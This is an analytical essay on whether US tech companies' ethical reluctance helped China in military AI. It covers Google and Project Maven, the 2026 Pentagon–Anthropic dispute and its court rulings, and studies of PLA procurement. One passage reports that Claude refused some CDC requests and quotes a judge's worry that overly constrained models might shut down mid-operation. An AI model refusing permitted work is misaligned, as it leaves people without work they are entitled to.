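China issued its first guidelines on AI ethics in September 2021, weeks before Chaillan said that Chinese companies invested in AI without regard to ethics. Verdict described the guidelines as focused on user autonomy and privacy. They came from an expert committee under the science ministry. The ministry has no authority over the PLA, which answers to the Communist Party's Central Military Commission.

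Xue and Guo found that Beijing heavily regulates AI made by companies, to keep it in line with the party's ideals, but sets few limits on the government's own use. They quoted a position paper on military AI in which China's foreign ministry said the technology should not become "a tool for waging war and pursuing hegemony", but a diplomatic paper is weak evidence of what the PLA does in practice. So Chaillan's description was wrong about Chinese companies and closer to the truth about the Chinese state.

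Fewer limits do not automatically produce better weapons. Shanahan said that weaker privacy protections let China and Russia collect data and build systems faster, but that having the data did not prove their militaries were good at fielding AI. Benjamin Boudreaux, an analyst at the research organization RAND whom Xue and Guo quoted, said that authoritarian governments also worry about systems they can't control, so they have their own reasons to test AI before they use it.

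### Policy changes since 2025

The second Trump administration has moved in the direction Chaillan wanted. Soon after taking office in January 2025, Trump rescinded President Biden's order on safety reporting by AI companies. A few days later he told federal officials to change policies that might inhibit AI development (Arbel and Tokson, 2026, *The AI Race Isn't Real*). These orders were mainly about civilian AI.

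In May 2025, Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth cut about half the staff of the Pentagon office that independently tests major weapons. In his January 2026 AI strategy memorandum, he told officials to write terms allowing "any lawful use" into AI contracts, the issue behind the dispute with Anthropic. The memorandum also created a board that could waive internal rules slowing AI projects.

It is difficult to tell whether looser ethics rules sped up adoption. The most visible step, the launch of the GenAI.mil chatbot service in December 2025, came before the memorandum. The cuts to weapons testing came before the launch, but they probably made little difference to a chatbot for office work. Hegseth's changes to contracting and security approval, or the rapid improvement of commercial models, could also explain faster adoption.

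Some critics worry instead that the Pentagon's safeguards are too weak. A host of the podcast Computer Says Maybe argued that the goal of beating China leads Congress to approve "effectively blank checks" and lets the military use AI in the most dangerous situations as fast as possible. An article in Just Security disputed the assumption that AI will decide a war between major powers, and said that concrete proof was still scarce. If AI matters less in war than its advocates think, delaying it for ethical reasons would do less harm.

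Klare pointed out in 2020 that the five principles would reduce the risks only if the Pentagon taught them to everyone involved and contractors followed them. A test exposed the fault in the targeting software that was right a quarter of the time. With less testing, troops would be more likely to discover such faults in combat.

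## Whether company reluctance gave China an advantage

Reluctant companies could give China an advantage only if they denied the Pentagon something it could not get elsewhere and the PLA got more from companies with less freedom to refuse. Chaillan assumed both in 2021. The first assumption is easier to check because the Pentagon and the companies have since put much of their dispute in writing.

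### Google's return to defense work

Project Maven continued without Google. Because Google finished its contract, the Pentagon had about nine months to prepare. Palantir, a data company that built its business selling to intelligence agencies, became the program's best-known supplier. In May 2024 the Pentagon awarded it a contract worth up to $480 million for the Maven Smart System, which combines data from drones, satellites and other sensors and helps staff pick out targets. Changing suppliers probably delayed the work, though it is unclear by how much. The software may also have been worse for a while, because Google's computer vision researchers were among the best in the world.

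In October 2018 Google backed away from a second project, the Pentagon's JEDI cloud contract. It withdrew from the bidding partly because it could not be sure the work would fit its new AI principles and partly because it lacked some of the required security certifications. The military did lose years on JEDI, but mostly because companies that wanted the work fought over it in court. The Pentagon chose Microsoft for the contract, worth up to $10 billion over ten years, and scrapped it in 2021 after Amazon and Oracle sued over the selection.

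Google was already returning to Pentagon work when Chaillan complained about it. In November 2021, a month after his interviews, Google executives said they would bid for JEDI's replacement, the Joint Warfighting Cloud Capability, if the Pentagon invited them. The head of Google Cloud had met senior Pentagon officials that month, according to a newsletter from Georgetown University's Center for Security and Emerging Technology (CSET). The Pentagon had named only Amazon and Microsoft as leading contenders. In December 2022, it split the contract, worth up to $9 billion, among Amazon, Google, Microsoft and Oracle.

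In December 2025, ten months after Google dropped its public pledge on weapons, its Gemini models became the first on GenAI.mil, which the Pentagon opened to more than three million staff and contractors. Officials said at the time that Claude, ChatGPT and Grok would soon follow. Vincent (2026) reports in *Grok and ChatGPT join Gemini in Pentagon’s enterprise genAI portal* that ChatGPT and Grok arrived on August 31, 2026. Both had clearance for the most sensitive unclassified data. OpenAI had announced a deal with the Pentagon in February, so ChatGPT took months to reach ordinary users even though its supplier was willing.

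Chaillan accused the technology industry of not caring about the contest with China, but the industry's politics have since changed. Transformer's *How Silicon Valley sold Washington an AI race* describes technology companies using that contest to argue for military partnerships and lighter regulation.

Chaillan's claim still has some basis for the years from 2018 to 2021, when Google stayed out of some military work on principle and the Pentagon did not have its help. But the loss was temporary, and other American companies filled much of the gap. Showing that it gave China a lasting advantage would require an example of something the PLA fielded in those years that the Pentagon could not field without Google.

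### The Anthropic dispute

The most serious refusal since Maven came from Anthropic, which was already doing extensive military work. Defense and intelligence agencies had used its Claude models since 2024. The company had a Top Secret facility clearance, which took 18 months of vetting, and in July 2025 it won a two-year Pentagon agreement worth up to $200 million. The US District Court for the Northern District of California's *Order on Cross Motions for Summary Judgment* (2026) lists these facts as accepted by both sides. Anthropic's usage policy for the military already allowed offensive cyber operations and the analysis of foreign intelligence, but it prohibited lethal autonomous warfare and mass surveillance of Americans.

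In the fall of 2025 the Pentagon and Anthropic began discussing how to put Claude on GenAI.mil. The Pentagon asked Anthropic to remove all its restrictions and accept "all lawful uses". Anthropic gave up most of them but kept those two.

Its chief executive, Dario Amodei, gave different reasons for each. He wrote in Amodei (2026), *Statement from Dario Amodei on our discussions with the Department of War*, published on February 26, that fully autonomous weapons "may prove critical for our national defense" but that current AI was too unreliable to run them. He said that Anthropic had offered to work with the Pentagon to make it more reliable, but that the Pentagon had not accepted. On surveillance, he argued from principle and from gaps in the law. The government can buy records of Americans' movements and web browsing without a warrant, and AI can assemble those records into a picture of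 anyone's life.

Pentagon spokesman Sean Parnell replied that mass surveillance of Americans was illegal and that the military had no interest in it, or in autonomous weapons that operate without human involvement, DW reported. The two sides may have meant different things by surveillance, since Amodei was worried about methods that are currently legal. But if Parnell's statement was accurate, Anthropic's limits withheld nothing the Pentagon planned to use, and the dispute was over who should set them.

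The Pentagon had a reasonable case. An officer planning an operation needs to know that the software will work and that nobody outside the chain of command can object halfway through. Emil Michael, the under secretary who led the negotiations, said Anthropic's leaders told him in December 2025 that the Pentagon would have to call them in real time for an exception to one of the limits. He also complained that an Anthropic executive had questioned the use of the company's technology in an operation. Amodei told the Pentagon that the company had no objection to that use, and the court found no evidence that Anthropic had tried to stop it.

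Joel Thayer of the America First Policy Institute, a think tank close to Trump, made the Pentagon's case more carefully than Trump or Hegseth did. In *AFPI Responds to Federal Court’s Ruling*, Thayer (2026) wrote that a company may criticize the government and turn down its business, but that a vendor keeping control over lawful military uses creates uncertainty for the people who depend on it.

Hegseth met Amodei on February 24 and praised Claude's "exquisite capabilities". He called Anthropic's concerns "understandable" but said many other Pentagon vendors had never raised them. He gave the company until 5 p.m. on February 27 to agree. If it didn't, he said, he would designate it a supply chain risk, a label Congress created for suppliers that an adversary might use to sabotage military systems. He said he might instead use the Defense Production Act, which lets the government direct private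 industry for national defense, to make Anthropic provide Claude without limits. Amodei pointed out that the first threat treated his company as a danger while the second treated its product as essential.

Anthropic refused. On February 27 Trump ordered every federal agency to stop using its products, but gave the Pentagon and others six months to phase them out. A little over an hour later, Hegseth ordered the designation and told military contractors to stop all commercial dealings with the company. The formal determination followed on March 3. The next morning Michael emailed Amodei a new draft of the contract and wrote, "I think we are very close here."

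### Two courts, two answers

Hegseth had based the designation on two laws, so the case went to two courts. On August 27, Judge Rita Lin in San Francisco struck down the designation made under one of them, along with Trump's ban and the order to contractors. She found that the government had punished Anthropic for its public criticism. The administration had conceded that Claude was no riskier than any other "black box" model, and nobody disputed that Anthropic could not see, change or switch off a model once the Pentagon had it. Lin also said the Pentagon was free to choose another supplier.

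On September 25 the federal appeals court in Washington upheld the designation under the other law, two to one. Judge Gregory Katsas wrote of the "deeply sobering prospect" that overly constrained models might shut down and cause an operation to fail, according to Reuters' *US appeals court upholds Pentagon’s blacklisting of Anthropic* (2026). Bloomberg Government's *Appeals Court Skeptical Anthropic Can Block US Supply-Risk Label* reported that at the May hearing he had worried that the model was unpredictable whatever its maker intended. The concern about unpredictability is a better argument than the one about sabotage. In 2025 the Centers for Disease Control and Prevention found that Claude refused some of its requests, although the agency was using the ordinary commercial version and Anthropic worked with it to fix the problem.

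Anthropic asked the full appeals court on October 13 to rehear the case. It argued that the decision leaves American companies open to punishment for refusing Pentagon demands, according to Law360's *Anthropic Urges DC Circ. To Revisit Defense Supply Risk Ban*. The petition was still pending in late November, when Morse (2026) predicted in *The D.C. Circuit Curbed Pro-executive Panels Before. Is Anthropic's Case Next?* that the court would probably agree to do so. At the start of December 2026, one designation had been struck down and the other was still in force.

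### What Anthropic's refusal cost the Pentagon

Anthropic's case doesn't fit Chaillan's picture of technology workers who despised the military but did business with China. The company wanted to keep its military customers and said it had given up several hundred million dollars in revenue by cutting off companies linked to the Chinese Communist Party. Amodei also offered to help the Pentagon move to another supplier.

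The refusal did disrupt the military's work. Claude was in use for intelligence analysis, operational planning and cyber operations, and people had to test replacements and rebuild whatever depended on it. In June the Pentagon was testing models from OpenAI, Google and xAI on classified systems, according to Tech Times' *The Pentagon Is Racing to Replace Anthropic's Claude* (2026). *DOD poised to move all classified AI workloads off Anthropic by October* (Vincent, 2026) reported that by September officials expected to finish moving classified work off Claude by October. On that schedule, the disruption would last roughly seven months, in a year when the military was trying to adopt AI quickly.

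How much Anthropic is to blame for it depends on one's view of the two limits. The Pentagon had worked under them since it started using Claude, and Amodei said that to his knowledge they had not slowed adoption. The Pentagon could have kept using the models for everything else while it looked for a supplier with no conditions. Hegseth's defenders would answer that a department should not build its operations on a product whose maker might refuse its next request, and that it is easier to leave early. That is a sensible reason to change suppliers, but it does not explain why contractors had to stop unrelated business with Anthropic.

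Parts of the government also kept working with Anthropic. In April 2026 the company briefed officials on Mythos, a new model with strong cybersecurity skills. According to news reports cited in the San Francisco case, the National Security Agency, part of the Defense Department, had begun to deploy it. In early September a senior Pentagon official had to reaffirm the blacklist after comments by Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick. In *Top Pentagon official reaffirms Anthropic blacklist despite Lutnick comments*, Curi (2026) described the administration as not entirely aligned.

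The Civil Rights Litigation Clearinghouse's docket for *Anthropic PBC v. United States Department of War* records that employees of OpenAI and Google filed a brief supporting Anthropic in a personal capacity. That should worry people who share Chaillan's view. The Pentagon could replace Claude because rival companies were willing to supply it. If their staff persuaded them to adopt the same two limits, the Pentagon would have to accept those limits, use weaker models or try to compel the companies. Former service secretaries and retired senior officers also filed in support of Anthropic, so military experience doesn't settle the matter in Hegseth's favor.

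The case also complicates the contrast between American companies that are free to refuse the government and Chinese companies that are conscripted. Hegseth never carried out his threat to use the Defense Production Act, so no court has decided whether the Act lets the government force a company to remove limits from an AI model. But an American company that refuses now risks losing government business, though it can challenge that in court.

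### What Chinese companies owe the PLA

Arthur Herman, writing for the Hudson Institute, a conservative think tank, claims that under Chinese law anything private companies develop in AI automatically belongs to the PLA. The best-known statute, the National Intelligence Law of 2017, is narrower. It requires organizations and citizens to support and cooperate with state intelligence work. That obligation is serious, because a company can't expect to beat the security services in court, but it is a duty to help when asked and doesn't give the PLA ownership of software. Military-civil fusion adds political pressure and money.

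Contracts are better evidence than statutes of what the PLA gets. *Harnessed Lightning*, a CSET report from October 2021, the month of Chaillan's first interviews, examined 343 AI-related equipment contracts from the 2020 public procurement records of PLA units and state-owned defense companies. It estimated that the PLA spent more than $1.6 billion a year on AI. Most of the suppliers were private technology companies founded after 2010 rather than old state-owned arms makers.

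*Pulling Back the Curtain on China's Military-Civil Fusion* (2025) repeated CSET's exercise with a larger sample of 2,857 award notices from 2023 and 2024. It focused on the 338 organizations that had won at least two contracts. About three-quarters were companies that reported no state ownership, although the big state-owned defense groups were still among the largest winners.

Chaillan was therefore right that private Chinese companies supply AI to the military on a considerable scale. The studies give less support to his explanation. The PLA advertises for suppliers and pays them, which it would hardly need to do if it already owned their work. Many of the winners are small, specialized companies that presumably bid for the money, much as Palantir did with Maven. The contracts don't show how often the state compels a company that would rather stay out. They also leave out secret purchases,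 and a signed contract doesn't prove that the software works.

Some large Chinese companies have reasons to avoid military work, or at least to appear to. When the Pentagon put Tencent on its list of Chinese military companies in January 2025, Tencent called the listing a mistake and denied being a military supplier. The drone maker DJI suspended business in Russia and Ukraine in 2022, saying it did not want its products used in combat. Both companies sell abroad and have a lot to lose from sanctions, so their statements are poor evidence of what they would do if the PLA privately asked for their help. Neither statement was a public refusal to serve China's own military, like Google's refusal over Maven. A Tencent engineer who organized such a refusal would take a far greater risk than Google's protesters did.

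Some Chinese military AI doesn't depend on the big technology companies. Herman mentions an AI program that designed a warship's electrical layout in about a day, work that the South China Morning Post said would normally take a human team a year. Military ship designers used the program.

### Commercial models and military use

Jim Waldo, a Harvard computer scientist, found the idea of the military leading AI research laughable. In response to Chaillan's complaint, he told The Washington Times that the military should instead use more of the AI that others develop. Paul Scharre, who studies military AI, makes a similar point about China. In a podcast interview with Luisa Rodriguez, he described the rivalry as an "adoption competition" over which military can absorb the technology, and noted that AI takes up only about 1 percent of the US defense budget.

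If they are right, comparisons of commercial models are a poor guide to who is ahead militarily. The American lead in those models is fairly short. Sebastian Raschka calculated in *How Far Behind Are Open-Weight Models?* (December 2026) that the best model anyone can download, China's Kimi K3.1 Pro, was about three months behind the best closed models on public sale. In October, the research group Epoch AI put the gap between open and closed models in cybersecurity at six to seven months.

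Anyone can download Kimi, so the PLA and the Pentagon can both run it without asking the company that made it. For models like this, it hardly matters whether the developer is patriotic, reluctant or under orders. A military still has to connect the model to its own data, test it and train people to use it. The Pentagon took almost nine months after launching GenAI.mil to offer ChatGPT on it, about three times as long as the lead Raschka measured.
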